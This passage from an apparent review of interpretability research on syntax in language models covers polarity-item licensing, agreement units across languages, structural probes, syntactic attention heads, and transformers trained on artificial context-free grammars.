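Removing one kind of context from the training data is the best test of generalisation, because a network that had memorised which words precede "any" would have no basis for predicting it in that context. But the network's category may not be exactly monotonicity, since the probe did well on embedded questions, which fit the monotonicity account poorly, and badly on superlatives.

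### Eight licensing contexts in Pythia-1B

Kumon and Yanaka looked for a shared mechanism at the level of attention heads and MLP blocks, using these pairs, slightly adapted here:

| Context | "Any" can follow | "Any" cannot follow |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | The host will sleep if the guest eats | The host will sleep while the guest eats |
| "No" | No students have liked | The students have liked |
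| "Only" before the subject | Only the boys have | Even the boys have |
| Quantifier | These are all of the students who showed | These are some of the students who showed |
| Embedded question | The senators wonder whether the man has found | The senators know that the man has found |
| Simple question | Has the actor sold | The actor sold |
| Superlative | This is the fastest kid that had liked | This is the fast kid that had liked |
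| "Only" inside a noun phrase | They are the only teachers that make | They are the upset teachers that make |

Patching between the two beginnings picked out components that varied across the eight contexts, which suggests that the same components do not compute monotonicity in all of them. With "no", some of the contributing attention layers come earlier than in other contexts, so information about the licensor reaches the last word earlier. The most influential attention and MLP blocks for conditionals differ from those for superlatives. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that Pythia-1B has no single mechanism for licensing, whether based on monotonicity or anything else. They suggest that each context needs a different combination of syntactic and semantic information. The syntactic part may still involve some shared components, because amplifying the three filler–gap heads noticeably improved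 accuracy on polarity items in BLiMP.

The lack of a single mechanism may be compatible with the LSTM result, because the experiments used different types of network and measured different things. Several heads could detect "no", "if" and "fastest" separately but all write to one direction that represents "a polarity item can come here". Patching heads would then reveal a separate mechanism for each of the eight licensing contexts, while a probe just before "any" would find the shared direction. Kumon and Yanaka trained DAS directions on filler–gap constructions but not on polarity items. Training a direction on seven of the licensing contexts and testing it on the eighth would show whether the separate mechanisms write to a common variable.

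The choice of sentences may also make polarity items look less unified than fillers. "Who" can be the filler in five of the seven filler–gap constructions, whereas the licensors of polarity items are nearly all different words, and a model presumably needs different components to recognise them. This difference in wording can't be the whole explanation, because clefts and topicalization have noun phrases as fillers and still use the same three heads.

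Finally, using separate mechanisms for two constructions counts against a model only if the grammar covers both with a single rule. If questions license "any" for a different reason than negation does, a model with two mechanisms could be closer to the correct grammar than a model with one.

### Different types of agreement

In English, verbs agree with their subjects, determiners with their nouns ("this key", "these keys"), and anaphors with the nouns they refer to ("the girl saw herself"). In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) tested whether all three types of agreement rely on the same units in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

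A unit here is one number in the residual stream after one layer. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers in each vector, which makes 76,800 units. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets of minimal pairs, the researchers chose units in three steps:

1. Run the model on the 1,000 grammatical and 1,000 ungrammatical sentences, and record the size of every unit's activation at the last token, ignoring its sign.
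2. Compare the two groups with a t-test, which measures the difference between their averages relative to the variation within them.
3. Keep the 1% of units with the highest results, or 768 units in GPT-2 XL.

The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers locate brain regions by comparing responses to two kinds of stimulus. Its results were stable, with 63% to 95% overlap between the units selected from two halves of the same set of pairs. The overlap was 1%, the level expected by chance, when the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" were randomly assigned to grammatical sentences.

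They then compared the units selected for different sets of pairs. The table gives the average percentage of units in common, within a category and with sets from all other categories:

| Category | Overlap within the category | Overlap with other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement | 68.9% | 10.1% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 40.3% | 9.5% |
| Anaphor agreement | 23.1% | 7.8% |
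| Filler–gap dependencies | 13.2% | 5.2% |
| Polarity items | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Islands | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Quantifiers | 2.1% | 3.0% |

The units selected for each of the three types of agreement also overlapped with those for the other two, by 15% to 23% on average, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and everything else. That comparison is more informative than the 68.9% for determiners and nouns, because many of the determiner–noun sets are slight variations on one template. No unit was selected for all 67 sets, so the study found no units that serve grammar in general. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma 3 4B, was selected for 52.

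The low figure for polarity items agrees with Kumon and Yanaka's result. The figure for filler–gap dependencies looks harder to reconcile with the three shared heads, but the two studies examined different points in the sentence. The heads act at the verb, before the gap, whereas Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured activations at the end of the sentence, after any error has occurred. A unit selected this way may respond to the wrong verb ending in "The cats annoys Tim" without helping the model choose the right one. Overlap among such units is therefore weak evidence about how the model computes agreement.

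In another control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changes the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. This is less than the overlap between types of agreement, as the researchers point out, but more than the overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar. The types of agreement may therefore overlap partly because their units respond to changes in individual words.

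To see whether the selected units affect behaviour, the researchers set them to zero and tested the model on the other half of the pairs. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for randomly chosen units. The drop was 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral 7B, but only 0.8 in a DeepSeek model. When they used an average activation instead of zero, the overall gap was smaller, with drops of 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones.

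*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) criticises an earlier study that selected units in much the same way as Kryvosheieva and colleagues. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer. Comparing activations tends to select these units, and setting them to zero damages the model's predictions in general. Kryvosheieva and colleagues' control with random labels makes it less likely that such outliers explain the overlap they found, but it doesn't show that the ablations harmed grammar in particular. They also didn't report removing the units for one type of agreement and testing another, which would test sharing directly. They describe their evidence for overlap as mainly correlational.

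### One number signal for English and Spanish

Researchers can also test for reuse by comparing languages. English and Spanish verbs both agree with their subjects in number, but with different words and endings, so a mechanism that works in both languages can't depend on particular verb forms.

An early study, *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024), patched activations in Gemma 2B between sentences with singular and plural subjects, in English and in Spanish. In both languages, the most influential attention head at the last word was L13H7. Its outputs for singular and plural subjects were at opposite ends of a single direction. The main agreement head in Pythia-1B is also labeled L13H7, but only by coincidence.

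In English, one neuron in the same layer's MLP takes this signal as input and contributed most to the choice of verb. Gemma's neurons can have positive or negative activations. This neuron's activation is positive after plural subjects, which favours "are" and "were", and negative after singular subjects, which favours "is" and "has". It affects Spanish verbs in the same way. The English and Spanish circuits don't match completely, because the MLP in layer 17 contributes more in Spanish and includes neurons specific to languages other than English.

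Ferrando and Costa-jussà then took the number direction from English sentences and added it to the head's output in Spanish sentences. This made the model switch from singular to plural verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting the direction did the opposite after plural subjects. Apart from the verbs, the most likely next words stayed mostly the same. The two languages thus share a head, a direction and at least some neurons. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B also have a main head of this kind. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the English direction completely reversed the Spanish predictions only for plural subjects.

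The circuit in Gemma 2B resembles the one in Pythia-1B, where a head also passes the subject's number along one direction to a few late neurons. The models have no units in common, so the similarity is in the algorithm, and only in its last part. The Pythia head reads mainly from the subject, while L13H7 in Gemma 2B attends broadly to the context. By layer 13, the representations of other words in the sentence already contain the subject's number, so earlier components must have moved it there. It is still unknown how either model selects the subject.

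### Directions across fifteen languages

Spanish and English are related and have similar word order. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, used a broader sample of fifteen languages, including Farsi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They studied four models, two of them explicitly multilingual (mGPT and tiny-aya-base) and two general-purpose (Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters), and three phenomena:

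- Subject–verb number agreement, in twelve languages: "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are".
- Gender agreement of pronouns, in thirteen languages: "James lied because he" and "Mary lied because she".
- Filler–gap dependencies with an object gap, in seven languages: "I know that she saw the" and "I know what she saw", followed by a full stop.

For each phenomenon, the researchers trained DAS directions in one language at every layer and at several positions, then applied them to the other languages. For example, if a direction learned from English also changes the verb's number in Bulgarian, the two languages share it. The method doesn't show which attention heads write to that direction.

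Directions worked across languages in all four models. Their average effect in other languages was significantly larger, at every position, than on either of two controls used to rule out trivial explanations. The first control used arbitrary continuations such as "dog" and "give", as in CausalGym. The second applied each direction to a different phenomenon, for instance a number direction to filler–gap sentences.

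A third test used new but grammatical continuations, such as "has" and "have" instead of "is" and "are", to check whether the directions were tied to particular words. The results held up well for number. For filler–gap sentences, transfer was better than with arbitrary words, but usually not significantly. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this partly to the smaller number of languages. They could not run this test for gender because pronouns had no suitable alternatives.

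For all three phenomena, transfer was stronger between languages with more similar syntax, which the researchers measured with a database of syntactic features. Language family predicted transfer less well. Transfer was significantly stronger within families than between them in some comparisons for number and gender, but in none for filler–gap dependencies.

A simple calculation shows how transfer can be partial. Suppose that Bulgarian encodes number along a direction c, and that the singular and plural vectors differ by an amount d along it. An intervention with the English direction a, where a and c both have length 1, moves the vector along c by

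d · (a · c)²

If the directions are identical, a · c is 1 and the intervention makes the full change. If they are 45 degrees apart, (a · c)² is 0.5 and the intervention makes half the change. Graded transfer is therefore compatible with each language having its own direction, close to the others.

Similar languages also tend to share more words and tokens, which could produce the same pattern without any similarity in grammar. Boguraev and colleagues found that these measures are closely correlated and that they had too little data to separate them. Shared tokens can't be the only cause, because directions also transferred between languages with different scripts.

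In mGPT, languages that exported directions well also tended to import them well. The researchers call these languages hubs. Hubs usually had syntax close to that of the other languages in the sample, and for each phenomenon this closeness was a better predictor than the amount of training data. Among English filler–gap constructions, by contrast, frequent ones tended to export and rare ones to import. The correlations for hubs come from only 7 to 13 languages, so they are suggestive at most.

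Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a similar gradient among units in Gemma 3 4B. On average, the units for agreement in Russian overlapped with those in English by 10.0%, while the Chinese units overlapped with the English ones by only 2.2%. Chinese lacks subject–verb agreement, and the closest pattern it has is that a noun determines which classifier follows a number. Across 57 languages, overlap between the units for subject–verb agreement correlated with syntactic similarity at 0.46. Across 90 languages, overlap ranged from zero for Tamil and Breton to 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech.

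Between them, the two studies also found that subject–verb agreement and anaphor agreement use some of the same units, but that directions for number had little effect on the gender of pronouns. We would expect separate directions for number and gender in a grammar, because changing a word's gender should not change its number. The two kinds of agreement could share the operation that copies a feature from one word to another, but neither study tested this.

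### A separate component for grammar

Linguists often treat grammar as a system separate from reasoning and knowledge of the world. Mahowald and colleagues (2024) drew a similar distinction for language models between formal competence, which is getting the form of language right, and functional competence, which is using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation. They suggested that models might benefit from separate mechanisms for each, like those in the human brain.

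Hanna and colleagues tested whether models already have this separation by finding circuits for ten tasks in five models with two to eight billion parameters. The formal tasks were subject–verb agreement, pronoun gender, polarity items, plurals of invented words ("one trult", "two trults"), and completing sentences like "Roses are a type of". The functional tasks included recalling capital cities, tracking which object is in which box, and choosing a year later than a given one.

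Each circuit consisted of edges, the connections between attention heads, MLP blocks, and the model's input and output. The researchers ranked the edges by a gradient-based estimate of their effect and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. The agreement circuit used 0.71% of all edges on average. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges the circuits shared by the number found in at least one of them. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. If each circuit had 100 edges, they would share about 26 in the first case and about 20 in the second. Much of the overlap came from a set of connections between MLP blocks that every circuit included.

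By this measure, the models have no distinct component for grammar. But counting edges gives important and unimportant ones equal weight, so Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks. They kept one task's circuit intact, replaced the activations in the rest of the model with those from a contrasting sentence, and measured how much of the normal performance on another task remained. The median was 11% between formal tasks, and 1% or 5% between formal and functional ones, depending on which circuit they used. When they grouped the tasks by these scores, all the formal tasks formed one cluster. The separation was clearer for circuits made of whole components or single neurons.

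The formal tasks therefore have something in common, but a circuit that recovers 11% of another task's performance is far from a general grammar component. The cluster is also broader than grammar, because knowing that a rose is a flower depends on word meaning. The study used only one task for each phenomenon, so it couldn't test whether a single rule uses the same edges in different constructions. Its polarity sentences, for example, compare only "ever" with "never", depending on whether a licensor is present.

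In a generative grammar, agreement and polarity licensing follow different rules that apply to the same structure, so the grammar doesn't predict that they will use the same operation. Both depend on which words form a constituent and how constituents contain one another. If a model has a component that serves grammar as a whole, that component would most plausibly build this structure.

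## Whether language models build sentence structure as trees

The rules of generative syntax apply to constituents, and constituents nest inside one another to form a tree. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", the noun phrase "the cabinet" is part of "to the cabinet", which is part of the subject. A language model that followed such rules would need some internal equivalent of this tree. Most studies that have looked for such a tree have used a simpler kind, called a dependency tree.

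A dependency tree links every word except the root, usually the main verb, to one other word, its parent, and has no nodes for phrases. In the example, "keys" depends on "rust", "to" on "keys", "cabinet" on "to", and each "the" on the noun after it. One can still find many constituents by taking a word and everything below it, which for "keys" gives "the keys to the cabinet". But in "The moose ate my pumpkin", both nouns depend directly on "ate", so the tree does not show that "ate my pumpkin" is a constituent and "the moose ate" is not.

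### The structural probe

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for dependency trees in ELMo, an LSTM model, and BERT, a transformer. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, so its attention heads can read from later words as well as earlier ones.

The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. "Keys" and "rust" are one link apart, while "cabinet" and "rust" are three links apart, although they are next to each other in the sentence. These distances determine the whole tree except for the direction of the links, because any two words at distance 1 must be neighbours. Hewitt and Manning therefore searched for a matrix B such that

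‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the model's vectors for the two words at one layer. They fitted B by gradient descent on newspaper sentences with known trees. The same matrix has to work for every sentence.

To see how this could work, leave out both instances of "the" and suppose that B maps the other four words to these points:

- rust: (0, 0, 0)
- keys: (1, 0, 0)
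- to: (1, 1, 0)
- cabinet: (1, 1, 1)

Each link in the tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to the others, so the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. It is 1² + 1² = 2 between "keys" and "cabinet", and 1² + 1² + 1² = 3 between "cabinet" and "rust". Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice.

Real vectors fit the tree only approximately. To turn the predicted distances into a tree, the researchers connect the closest words first and skip any link that would close a loop. Suppose the probe predicts 0.9 for "keys" and "to", 1.1 for "to" and "cabinet", 1.2 for "keys" and "rust", and more for all other pairs. These distances give the correct tree. If the probe instead predicted 1.0 for "cabinet" and "rust", that link would replace the one between "keys" and "rust", and only two of the three links would be correct.

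The table shows the percentage of correct links on new sentences:

| Source of the tree | Correct links |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% |
| An untrained LSTM layer on top of ELMo's word vectors | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained network does fairly well, so a probe can guess many links from the words and their neighbours. The trained models do much better, which means training added information about the tree. This information takes up few dimensions. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024, but a probe that reduces them to 64 or 128 finds the links about as well as one that keeps more.

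A separate probe uses the squared length of a word's transformed vector to predict how many links separate the word from the root. In the example, the squared lengths are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and "rust" is the root because its squared length is 0. The probe identified the correct root in 90.1% of sentences at layer 16 of BERT-large. Neither probe labels the links, for instance as subject or object. The Polar Probe, from *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024), extends the method to also predict the links' labels and directions.

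In the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt looked at four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe still placed the subject and verb close together. The results were similar when the verb was wrongly plural, so BERT may not just be matching words by grammatical number. But BERT's input included the verb in every sentence, so these examples don't show that it uses the tree to choose a verb.

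### Attention heads that follow syntactic links

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined the 144 attention heads of BERT-base. For each word, they treated the other word to which a head gave the most attention weight as that head's prediction. They then checked how often the predictions matched links in the dependency tree. The method requires no training, so it cannot learn syntax by itself. As a baseline, they always predicted the word at the best fixed distance, such as the next word.

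| Link | Example | Best head | Accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | "the", "keys" | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Object and verb | "pumpkin", "ate" | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | "to", "cabinet" | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and verb | "keys", "rust" | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All links | | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Some heads specialise in one kind of grammatical link. Head 8-10 attends from objects to their verbs, and for words that are not nouns it attends mostly to a marker that separates passages of text. Clark and colleagues suggest that this lets the head do nothing when its function doesn't apply. The result is weaker for the link between subjects and verbs, which agreement depends on.

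No single head covers the whole tree. A probe trained to combine the attention weights of all the heads with information about the words found the correct parent for 77% of words. The tree, if there is one, is therefore spread over many heads. Attention weights also show only where a head reads from, not what it copies or whether later layers use it.

### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

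In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested whether such heads matter by interfering with their development. They trained BERT-base models from scratch and used Clark and colleagues' method to track how well the attention heads matched dependency trees. The match improved abruptly as the training loss began to fall steeply, between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs rose sharply soon afterwards.

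The order of events suggests that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention, but a third change in the model could have caused both. Chen and colleagues therefore trained other models with an extra term in the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum runs over all pairs of words linked in the dependency tree, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises the model for attending along syntactic links, and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows averages over three random seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of general language tasks.

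| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 59% | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 69% | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 74% | 75% |

Suppression lowered accuracy on BLiMP, and Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability to develop. The penalty could also have made the model worse in general, because words with a syntactic link are useful clues to each other's meaning, as "builds" and "ugly" are for "nests" in "builds ugly nests". But a general decline is not enough to explain the lower BLiMP score, since the model with rewarded attention had an even higher loss and lower GLUE scores and still reached 74%.

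Suppressing syntactic attention lowered accuracy from 74% to 67%, where guessing gives 50%, so the suppressed model must have other ways to choose the grammatical sentence, and "necessary" is still too strong a word. The suppressed model's loss dropped suddenly at about 6,000 steps, before syntactic attention normally appears. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to a strategy that competes with syntactic attention. They also acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it needs. In ordinary training, random seeds with more syntactic attention did not produce more capable models, so beyond some threshold more of it may not help.

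Intervening during training has a clear advantage over ablation. Removing a syntactic head from a finished model may make it fail because other components depend on that head, even if the model could have learned the same grammar without it. Chen and colleagues intervened during training, which gave the model a chance to learn the grammar another way, but it only partly succeeded.

### Whether better trees go with better grammar

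If models use trees to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, those with more accurate trees should do better on BLiMP. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and T5. They trained the structural probe and two other syntactic probes on each model and measured how well the probes recovered the trees of BLiMP's grammatical sentences.

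Across the models, the structural probe's accuracy explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP scores, which was not statistically significant. It explained less than 1% for subject–verb agreement and nothing for filler–gap dependencies. The only significant relation was for anaphor agreement, as in "the girl saw herself", where the probe's accuracy explained 27% of the variation. But a control probe that measured similarity between words, not syntax, also predicted scores in one of BLiMP's categories, irregular word forms. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suspect that the result for anaphors is a coincidence.

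They also looked at single links, such as the one between subject and verb in agreement sentences, because a whole tree contains many links that don't matter for a given minimal pair. They chose four difficult sets of pairs, two on agreement and two on filler–gap dependencies. In three of them, for most models, the probe and the model were either both right or both wrong on 40% to 60% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both answered at random.

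The study shows that a high probe score isn't enough by itself to argue that a model has good grammar, but it doesn't show that the models make no use of trees. BLiMP's templates often allow shortcuts, so a model could have an accurate tree and not need it. Also, GPT-2 and similar models predict a verb from the words before it, while the structural probe measures the subject–verb link using vectors that include the verb's own. The link it finds may therefore appear only after the model has predicted the verb.

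### A distinction missing from dependency trees

The probes so far look for dependency trees, which leave out much of the structure that generative linguists propose. Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, found a way to use a dependency probe to look for some of it. She compared sentences like these:

- Raising: "They seemed to annoy him."
- Control: "They wanted to annoy him."

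The two sentences have the same dependency tree, but most generative linguists assign them different structures. In the raising sentence, "they" starts as the subject of "annoy" and moves to the front. In the control sentence, "they" is the subject of "wanted", and "annoy" has a silent subject that refers to the same people. One sign of the difference is that "There seemed to be a problem" is grammatical, while "There wanted to be a problem" is not. "Seemed" gives its subject no role of its own, so even the empty word "there" can be its subject.

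In many generative analyses, the part after "wanted" also has an extra layer of structure around it, which puts "they" further from "to", "annoy" and "him" than in the raising sentence. Kennedy predicted that the structural probe would show the same difference, even though it was trained only on dependency trees. She generated 33,120 sentences from six raising verbs and six control verbs and tested eight models: two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. The table gives the average predicted distances for word pairs that the probe had linked correctly.

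| Word pair | Links in the dependency tree | Control | Raising |
|---|---|---|---|
| "they" and "annoy" | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| "they" and "to" | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| "they" and "him" | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| "annoy" and "him" | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The first three distances were significantly longer in control sentences, as predicted. The last pair is a check, because both words are inside the embedded clause and the extra layer doesn't separate them. Since "to" is below the extra layer, it should behave like "annoy" and "him", but only RoBERTa-large and the larger Qwen2.5 model showed a significant difference for it. Kennedy suggests that vectors may encode structure differently for words with so little meaning.

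Kennedy's evidence comes from the models' vectors rather than from their choices between sentences. It is correlational, because she did not change the vectors to see whether the predictions changed. Still, the distances show that the vectors distinguish two groups of verbs beyond what the dependency tree requires.

It is less clear whether the distances reflect an extra layer of structure. With "wanted", "they" refers to whoever does the wanting, while "seemed" gives "they" no comparable role, and Kennedy accepts that this difference in meaning could produce the result. GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 read from left to right, so the vector for "they" is identical in both sentences and the whole difference comes from the later words. The vectors for those words could reflect the earlier verb's meaning without encoding a larger clause. Kennedy reasonably argues that one shouldn't try to separate syntax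 from meaning completely, but the generative analysis makes a specific claim about the size of the clause. She proposes testing more constructions to see whether larger clauses consistently lead to longer distances.

### Changing structural information inside a model

In 2021, Tucker, Qian and Levy edited models' internal vectors to change the structural information that syntactic probes had found there. According to Agarwal and colleagues, these edits could change a model's behaviour in the expected way, but not consistently across models or probes.

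Newer evidence comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They start from the problem that simply adding up word vectors gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same representation. A model could avoid this by combining each word with its role in the sentence before adding:

representation ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

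Each f is a vector for a word, called a filler (a broader sense than in filler–gap dependencies), and each r is a vector for a role such as subject or object. The operation ⊗ multiplies every number in f by every number in r. In the simplest case, the sum is a grid with a row for each word and a column for each role. The grid for "cats chase dogs" has 1s where "cats" meets "subject" and where "dogs" meets "object", and the grid for "dogs chase cats" has the 1s in different places. W and b then turn the grid into a vector like those in the model.

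McCoy, Soulos and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal representations of seven language models. When they replaced a representation with the formula's approximation, the models behaved largely as before. They also used the formula to edit structure without changing the words. For example, they moved "clever" from the role of subject adjective to that of object adjective in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". The model then behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

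This is stronger evidence than a probe can provide, because the edit changes a grammatical relation and the output changes to match. Most of the patching experiments on agreement replaced one subject with another and left the relations between the words unchanged. The formula, fitted to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, also worked for sentences in which it was. There would be no reason to expect this if the model stored each combination of word and role separately.

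A set of roles need not form a tree. "Subject adjective" and "object adjective" could be two slots in a flat list, which would need new slots for every additional level of embedding, whereas recursive rules would not. Roles in this formalism can also be positions in a tree, so the result is compatible with a tree too. But the method replaces whatever process produced the representation with a single formula, so it doesn't show how the model works out that "clever" belongs with "doctor".

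Structural information can also affect predictions by degrees. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied verb bias, a verb's tendency to appear with one sentence structure more than another. They found a direction for this bias in language models' vectors, and moving a vector in that direction shifted which structures the model preferred. A generative grammar specifies which structures a verb allows, but usually not how often speakers choose each one. A model has to predict both, so its representation of structure may mix rules with frequencies.

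### An operation that builds trees

The experiments so far show that researchers can decode much of a dependency tree from a model's vectors, and that some structural information affects the model's predictions. None identifies an operation that builds the tree.

An operation like Merge would have to form small constituents before the larger ones that contain them. *Derivational Probing* (2025) combines the structural probe with a measure of how information builds up from layer to layer, which could reveal this order. But small constituents might also appear first because their words are close together. More convincing evidence would be a single set of components that forms constituents of every size, along with a demonstration that blocking it at one level of the tree also prevents the larger constituents above that level from forming.

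Researchers could also test whether a model uses a grouping by changing the grouping while keeping the words the same. After "The guard near the doctors who", the next verb can be "was" if "who" refers to the guard, or "were" if it refers to the doctors. An intervention that switched the grouping should switch this verb but not the main verb, such as "is" in "The guard near the doctors who were tired is leaving", because "guard" is the head of the subject either way. If both verbs changed, the intervention would only have changed which noun was more prominent.

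Such tests are also harder with natural language because linguists disagree about the correct tree for many sentences. Researchers can avoid this problem by training models on artificial grammars, where they wrote the rules and know the structure of every sentence.

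## Parsing algorithms in transformers trained on artificial grammars

The artificial grammars in this research are context-free, meaning that each rule, such as NP → Det N, rewrites one symbol as a sequence of symbols regardless of what surrounds it. Researchers know which algorithms can find a sentence's parse tree under such a grammar, so they can look for signs of those algorithms inside a trained model.

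### Filling in a table

Take this small grammar:

- S → NP VP
- NP → Det N
- VP → V NP
- Det → the
- N → dog, cat
- V → saw

Parsing a sentence means finding the tree that these rules give it. The standard approach is dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem first and stores the answers for use in larger parts. The answers go into a table, where the entry DP(i, j, a) is true if symbol a can produce words i to j. For a rule a → b c, DP(i, j, a) is true if there is a word k at which the span can be split so that

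DP(i, k, b) and DP(k+1, j, c) are both true.

For "the dog saw the cat", the algorithm works from short spans to long ones:

| Span length | True entries | Built from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Det at 1 and 4, N at 2 and 5, V at 3 | the words themselves |
| 2 | NP over 1–2, NP over 4–5 | Det and N |
| 3 | VP over 3–5 | V at 3 and NP over 4–5 |
| 4 | none | |
| 5 | S over 1–5 | NP over 1–2 and VP over 3–5 |

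The S covers the whole sentence, so the sentence is grammatical, and tracing back the entries that produced the S gives the parse tree. The number of steps grows with the cube of the sentence's length, even though the number of possible trees can grow exponentially.

Some true entries in the table don't belong to the final tree. If we add rules for prepositional phrases and parse "the man near the dog saw the cat", the table has an S over the last five words, because "the dog saw the cat" is itself a sentence. But no rule can combine that S with "the man near", so the final tree doesn't include it. The more unused entries of this kind a grammar allows, the less a parser can rely on nearby words.

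### A transformer trained on seven-level grammars

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, designed grammars in which many plausible partial parses turn out to be wrong. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down, as in 18 → 14 15 13. The hardest grammar has only three words, written 1, 2 and 3, and five levels of three symbols each between the words and the root. Half of its sentences have between 191 and 302 words, and Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a person might need scratch paper and half an hour to check whether one is grammatical. A grammar derived from English newspaper text is much easier, and a transformer with about 100,000 parameters can learn it.

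They describe their sentence structure as recursive, but no symbol can contain another copy of itself the way a noun phrase can contain another noun phrase. The trees always have the same depth. The experiments therefore test hierarchy but not unlimited embedding.

The main model used the GPT-2 Small architecture and had 86 million parameters. It learned from 4.9 billion tokens of randomly generated sentences, without any parse trees. Allen-Zhu and Li gave it the first 50 words of new sentences and used dynamic programming to check its completions. Most completions followed the rules perfectly. The grammar generates more than 10⁸⁰ sentences, so the model can't have memorised them.

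To find out what the model encodes, they trained linear probes on the vectors in its last layer. For every word, the probes predicted which symbol is above it at each level of the tree and whether a constituent ends there. The table shows results for the hardest grammar. Divergence measures how far the model's next-word probabilities are from the true ones, so lower is better.

| Model | Divergence | Symbols just above the words | Symbols at the middle level | Symbols just below the root |
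|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 design | 0.00455 | 100% | 94.3% | 85.9% |
| Attention that uses relative positions | 0.00043 | 100% | 94.8% | 93.5% |
| Fixed, uniform attention | 0.00112 | 100% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| Untrained model | – | 71.3% | 44.6% | 68.6% |

These probes read the vectors of the whole sentence, because the symbols above a word often depend on what comes later. At the last word of a constituent, the vectors at that word and its immediate neighbours were enough. In the English example, this would mean that the model stores the NP "the dog" at "dog" and the VP "saw the cat" at "cat". The VP label at "cat" and the position where the previous constituent ends together give the entry DP(3, 5, VP). The probes cover only entries on the correct tree, not the false leads.

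A parser also has to combine entries. To form the S, it needs the NP stored at "dog" and the VP stored at "cat", so an attention head at "cat" should read from "dog". Most of the model's attention depended on the distance between words, so Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention for each distance and looked at the remainder. It was strongest between words that end constituents, and a word at the end of one constituent attended most to the nearest ends of others, at every level of the tree. They point out that generating a sentence requires a second table, which records which symbols can come next, such as a VP after "the dog". Filling in that table also requires looking back to an earlier constituent end.

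They conclude that the model largely imitates dynamic programming, but concede that identifying its specific implementation is "nearly impossible". The same dynamic programming table can be filled in exponentially many ways. A parser can try the splits of a span in any order, skip entries it doesn't need, and break three-symbol rules into pairs in different ways.

The results from the model with fixed attention make the attention patterns weaker evidence than they look. Each of its heads takes a plain average over the previous 1, 3, 7 or more words, up to 255, whatever those words are. Its heads can't select constituent ends, yet the model encodes the symbols as accurately as the best models and predicts the next word better than the original GPT-2 design. Its vectors are somewhat wider, at 1,024 dimensions instead of 768, and its predictions are still worse than those of the model with relative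 positions. Allen-Zhu and Li take that gap as a sign that attention based on position alone is not enough. Even so, a model can evidently achieve most of the same performance without selective attention between constituent ends. A study of bracket languages by Wen and colleagues (2023) gives another reason for caution about inferring algorithms from attention patterns.

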